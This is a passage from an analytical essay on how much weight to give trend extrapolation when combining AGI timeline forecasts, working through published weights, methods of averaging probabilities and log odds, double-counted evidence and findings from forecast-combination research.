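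In a reply to a commenter, Scher gave a looser version of the lower limit, saying that at least 20% of the weight should come from forecasts that rest substantially on extrapolating recent progress. This is much easier to satisfy, because a judgement by someone who spends hours with the newest models might qualify.

### What a weight can mean

A weight can be the probability that a method is right. A forecaster who gives extrapolation a weight *w* in this sense would calculate:

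chance of AGI by a date = *w* × chance if extrapolation is right + (1 − *w*) × chance if it is wrong

Bayes' rule then changes the weight as results come in. Suppose extrapolation starts at 20%, and each year's results are three times as likely if it is right as if it is wrong. Its weight rises to 43% after one year and passes 95% after four, so fixed limits make little sense under this method. One good reason for an upper limit, though, is that with enough data the method puts almost all the weight on the best available model, even if every model is wrong, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research.

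A weight can also be a method's share in an average, chosen because the average forecasts better than the individual methods, none of which has to be right. Forecasters usually set such shares from past errors, but nobody has past errors for an event that has never happened, so they have to use errors in forecasting related things, such as benchmark scores. Scher's reply describes weighting models by "how good and useful they seem", which fits a share in an average better than a probability.

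### Two sets of published weights

For support, Scher cites Steinhardt, who ran the benchmark contest described earlier. In 2022 Steinhardt published rough weights for different ways of thinking about future AI systems: 4 for current machine learning, 3 for complex systems in general, 2 for thought experiments, and 1.7 shared among six narrower comparisons, including evolution, the economy and human beings. Current machine learning therefore received about 37% of the total weight.

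Steinhardt's weights are for predicting what future systems will be like, not when they will arrive, so they support Scher only by analogy. The analogy also fits the lower limit better than the upper one. Steinhardt thought a 5 to 1 ratio between the weights on current machine learning and thought experiments was indefensible in either direction. If those were the only two approaches, current machine learning would have to get between 17% and 83% of the weight.

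Epoch AI has published weights for AI timeline models. In 2023, eight of its staff rated how likely each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate.

| Model | What it relies on | Average weight | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compute suggested by brains and evolution | 0.50 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | How long people have tried without success | 0.28 | 11% |
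| Phase transitions | How often the economy has moved to a far more productive system | 0.16 | 8% |
| Insights-based model | The rate of past discoveries in AI | 0.03 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | When people could simulate a human brain | 0.03 | 25% |

The combined median was 2089. For judgement-based forecasts, the staff rated how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Samotsvety got 0.40, Metaculus 0.23, Cotra 0.17, the writer Holden Karnofsky 0.12 and the AI Impacts survey 0.08. The combined median of these forecasts was 2045.

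None of the five models extrapolates what AI systems can do, so the list lacks something Scher considers essential. Epoch AI thought most of the forecasters who used judgement were probably relying on recent progress and on trends in research inputs, so extrapolation probably came in through their forecasts instead. Someone who gives judgement 40% of the total weight, and thinks half of that judgement reflects recent progress, already gives extrapolation Scher's 20% without using a separate model for it.

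The averages also don't show how much the staff disagreed. One person gave biological anchors a weight of 83% and another gave it 14%. Applying their full sets of weights to the probabilities in the table gives about a 41% and a 16% chance of AGI by 2050, respectively.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

Epoch AI combined the models by averaging their probabilities, on the reasoning that each starts from different assumptions and the weight stands for the chance that those assumptions hold. It combined the judgements by averaging the logarithms of their odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds together with the weights as powers:

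combined odds = (odds from A)^*w* × (odds from B)^(1 − *w*)

*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the same division. It prefers using odds to combine experts' considered views, because that method did better than averaging probabilities in two large comparisons on real questions. For models that can't all be true, it recommends averaging probabilities. Its example is a forecaster who estimates an AI timeline once assuming AI will come from transformer-like methods and again assuming it will come from emulated brains.

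Averaging probabilities and averaging log odds differ most when one forecast is close to zero. With equal weights on forecasts of 50% and 0.1%, averaging the probabilities gives 25%, but averaging the log odds gives only 3%. With log odds, one near-zero forecast can pull the result close to zero. That is appropriate if the forecast comes from someone with excellent information, but a serious mistake if it comes from a model that may be wrong.

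Extrapolation and biological anchors don't fit either case neatly. Both could be partly right, so their assumptions aren't mutually exclusive, and neither is anyone's considered view. A commenter on the guide raised this problem, noting that people's judgements are models too. The reply was that which case applies probably depends on how far the forecasts use different information. For this pair, calculating the answer both ways is safest.

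Suppose a forecaster's extrapolation gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Biological anchors, in its original form, gave 8%.

| Weight on extrapolation | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 12% |
| 50% | 29% | 23% |
| 95% | 48% | 47% |

For instance, if odds of 1 and 0.087 get equal weight, the combined odds are the square root of their product, or 0.295. That is a probability of 23%.

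In this example, the choice of weight matters much more than the averaging method. Epoch AI warned that the averaging method mattered more for its combined model timeline, but on the figures in its table, switching methods moves the chance by 2050 only from 29% to 24%, far less than the gap between the two staff members.

Whether a range of 16% to 48% is too wide to be useful depends on the decision. A precaution that helps only if AGI arrives by 2030 is worth taking if the chance of arrival by then is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

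- If it would prevent a loss ten times its cost, the threshold is 10%, and every weight within Scher's limits justifies it.
- If it would prevent a loss four times its cost, the threshold is 25%. Extrapolation then needs at least 40% of the weight when the forecaster averages probabilities, or 55% with log odds.
- If it would prevent a loss only one and a half times its cost, the threshold is 67%, and no weight justifies it.

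The weight given to extrapolation also matters only to the extent that the methods disagree. With corrected growth rates, biological anchors points to the early 2030s. If the corrected version gave 40% by 2030 instead of 8%, Scher's limits would produce 42% and just under 50%, and few decisions would depend on the difference. By late 2026, the more important question was whether the agreement between methods was real.

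### Counting the same evidence twice

Most of the forecasts that Scher would combine already contain some of the same trends. The structured model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* is a weighted mixture of forecasts from coding speed-ups, company revenue and METR's time horizons. Suppose someone gives 40% to METR's trend, 40% to a structured model that gets half its result from that trend, and 20% to biological anchors. Extrapolation then has 60% of the weight, though they might say it has 40%.

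Overlap is most harmful when a forecaster treats agreement as confirmation, as Kokotajlo did with the AI Futures Project's three methods in August 2026. He then added a fourth, based on his estimate that progress had run at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. This method put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, so he moved his forecast a month earlier. But the 75% estimate partly depends on how much AI speeds up research, which is close to what the coding method measures. If the speed-up is smaller than he thinks, both methods give dates that are too early.

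Simply averaging forecasts counts a shared trend only once. If two forecasters both know the trend and one also knows about a coming chip shortage, the average gives the trend its full effect but the shortage only half of its proper effect. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes this as a general problem, since any weight on a forecast applies to both its shared and its private information. Giving shared information too much weight can even improve the combined forecast if private information would otherwise get too little.

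It is tempting to conclude that overlap calls for less weight on extrapolation, but the mathematics doesn't always support that. For two unbiased forecasts with typical errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, whose errors have correlation *r*, the weight on the first that minimises the expected squared error is:

*w* = (*s*₂² − *r s*₁*s*₂) / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*r s*₁*s*₂)

Suppose extrapolation is typically wrong by five years and a structured model by ten. If their errors are independent, extrapolation should get 80% of the weight. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it should get all of the weight, because adding the model no longer improves the combined forecast. If the two error sizes were swapped, the same correlation would reduce extrapolation's weight to zero. Correlated errors therefore make it more important to know which method is more accurate, and nobody can yet measure that for AGI.

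### A small community

A reader of Epoch's review pointed out that Karnofsky and Cotra influence each other heavily in conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety already take biological anchors into account. The reader saw a "severe echo chamber effect" and therefore gave much more weight to outside views such as semi-informative priors.

The first half of this argument is strong. If *N* forecasters each have a typical error *s*, and any two of their errors have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is:

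*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging eight forecasts makes the typical error 25% smaller than one forecaster's, and averaging a million makes it only 29% smaller. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) makes the same point about bias from shared information, which doesn't shrink as the crowd grows. So when a dozen well-known forecasters all move their medians earlier in the same month, a reader learns little more than if two of them had.

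The second half is weaker, because an independent forecast can still be poor. By the earlier formula, an independent forecast with three times the error of its rival should get only 10% of the weight. Semi-informative priors is also not wholly outside the community, since Davidson built both it and one of the main compute-based models. Better independent evidence might come from people who know about chip factories, power grids or the adoption of new technology and have no settled view on AGI.

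### If the favoured method is wrong

A forecaster who gives a method a 50% chance of being right must also say what they expect if it is wrong. In the debate that Habryka published, Erdil gave compute-based models even odds. He said that if he accepted them fully, he would more or less agree with Cotra, which would have cut his median timeline from 40 years to about 13.

A simple calculation shows how half the weight can have such a large effect. Suppose the favoured method gives AGI the same chance each year, with a median wait of 13 years, and that if the method is wrong, the yearly chance is lower and the median wait is 100 years.

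| Weight on the favoured method | Median of the mixture |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14 years |
| 80% | 17 years |
| 50% | 31 years |
| 20% | 69 years |

At a weight of 50%, the mixture reaches its median only when the favoured method already gives about an 80% probability that AGI has arrived. The forecast assumed for the other half matters nearly as much as the weight. If its median is 30 years instead of 100, the mixture's median falls from 31 years to 19.

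Erdil acknowledged that he had to assume some typical timescale, and he chose a long one. A forecaster can't simply be "more uncertain" about the date, because any distribution assumes such a timescale.

Cotra thought the 50% was too low for a hypothesis as broad as compute-based forecasting, which covers many possibilities, from agents built on language models to simulated evolution. In her view, someone could have started with even odds on whether AI would become more interesting as compute grew or stay dull for lack of some deep insight, but events since then should have moved them a long way towards the first view.

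Her objection applies to extrapolation too. "AI will keep improving at roughly the recent pace" is a broad claim that deserves a high weight. "Time horizons will double every 3.6 months until they reach a working year, and that will be AGI" is much narrower and deserves less. A forecaster who justifies a high weight by citing the broad claim shouldn't apply that weight to a date derived from the narrow one.

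Members of the AI Futures Project make a similar allowance when they adjust their own model. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60%. This is equivalent to giving the model 86% of the weight if he thought an Automated Coder had no chance of arriving by then should the model be wrong, or 80% if he thought the chance would still be 20%. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland moved the median by about a year and a half, but moved the date by which the probability reaches 90% from 2062 to 2085. Doubt about a model should usually move the late dates more than the median, since most of the ways the model could be badly wrong involve a long delay.

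### What research on combining forecasts has found

Statisticians have good evidence about how to combine forecasts, though almost none of it concerns events like AGI. Wang and colleagues report that a plain average with equal weights often beats more sophisticated weighting. Researchers usually attribute this "forecast combination puzzle" to errors in estimating the weights. When the record of past forecasts is short, those errors can reduce accuracy by more than the best weights would improve it. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series, a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

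AGI forecasts have essentially no track record, which favours weighting methods equally. But extrapolation's share then depends on how a forecaster counts the methods. With one extrapolation and one structured model, extrapolation gets 50%. If time horizons, index scores and revenue each count as a separate method, it gets 75%. The review's other advice is more helpful here. Combining forecasts works best when they are accurate and different from one another, and forecasts built from largely the same information add little.

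Small differences in weight are rarely worth arguing about. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) found that two combinations of the same models differ meaningfully only when their weights are surprisingly far apart. In the example for 2030, raising the weight on extrapolation from 45% to 55% changes the combined estimate by four percentage points, about as much as lowering the extrapolated estimate from 50% to 40%.

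#### Simple methods against complex ones

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The simple method was at least about as accurate in 84% of the comparisons, and across the papers that gave figures, the complex methods had 27% more error on average. For extrapolation alone, the simple method did as well or better in 51 of 62 comparisons.

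This is weaker support than it appears for drawing a line through METR's data instead of building a model with dozens of inputs. Many of the tests covered forecasts only 1 to 18 months ahead. Green and Armstrong also call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, so breaking a problem into parts can count as simple, and a clear calculation of compute needed and compute available might too. They also judged for themselves which methods were simple, and they describe their estimate as rough.

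The simple methods that won were often very cautious. One of the best was the no-change forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the latest one after any seasonal adjustment. Applied to time horizons in February 2025, it would have predicted that AI would still be limited to one-hour tasks in November 2026, when the actual figure was about 40 hours. A method that does well on sales and unemployment figures can fail badly on a quantity that grows tenfold a year. So the research gives much more reason to distrust complicated models than to trust an exponential trend.

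### Whether the weight should fall with distance

Scher's limits are the same for a forecast of 2027 and a forecast of 2045, but some evidence suggests that they should differ. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) describes a system of 99 rules that weights several extrapolations according to how far ahead the forecast is, how variable the data are and what experts know about their causes. Compared with equal weights, the system reduced error by 18% one year ahead and by 42% six years ahead. A later study that automated the choice of rules found a smaller reduction of 15% at six years.

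Knowing the causes therefore seems to help more with longer-range forecasts. This is indirect evidence about AI, because the rules were used to choose between extrapolations, not between an extrapolation and a structured model. In a related and more relevant result, when experts thought the forces acting on a quantity opposed its past trend, ignoring the trend reduced forecast error by 18% one year ahead and 40% six years ahead.

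Armstrong and colleagues advise forecasters to consider weakening a trend when they look further ahead than their data reach back. METR's data begin with GPT-2 in 2019, so by this rule forecasters can extend the long-run trend unchanged until about 2034, and the faster pace since 2024 until about the end of 2029. The direct evidence for the rule is thin. It comes from one study that forecast new medicines' first-year sales from 13 weeks of sales, and improved its forecasts by averaging the growth of similar products. Armstrong and colleagues also warn against weakening a long, steady trend whose causes are likely to continue, and give Moore's law as their example.

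The causes of AI progress seem likely to continue for two or three years, but some of them can't continue for ten. Unlike a trend line, a structured model can include that limit.

Extrapolation should lose weight only if its errors grow faster than those of the alternatives, and the errors of structured models can also compound over long forecasts. After six years, Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress alone makes the forecast of effective compute too low by a factor of about 150. The case for giving models more weight therefore depends on keeping their inputs up to date. If the inputs are out of date, a forecaster would do better to spread the remaining weight over several methods and accept a wide range of dates.

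Giving extrapolation a weight of about 80% for the next three years and 30% for the second half of the 2030s would be consistent with this evidence, although the research doesn't establish either number. But using different weights for different dates can produce contradictory probabilities. Suppose extrapolation gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 and 80% by 2035, while a model gives 10% and 25%. With 80% of the weight on extrapolation for 2030 and 30% for 2035, the mixture gives 50% by 2030 and 42% by 2035. The chance by 2035 can't be lower, because AGI that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2035.

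The forecaster should instead apply the later weight to the chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035, assuming it hasn't arrived before then. Extrapolation puts that chance at 50% and the model puts it at 17%, so the mixture gives 27%. Adding 27% of the remaining half to the original 50% chance of arrival before 2030 gives a 63% chance by 2035.
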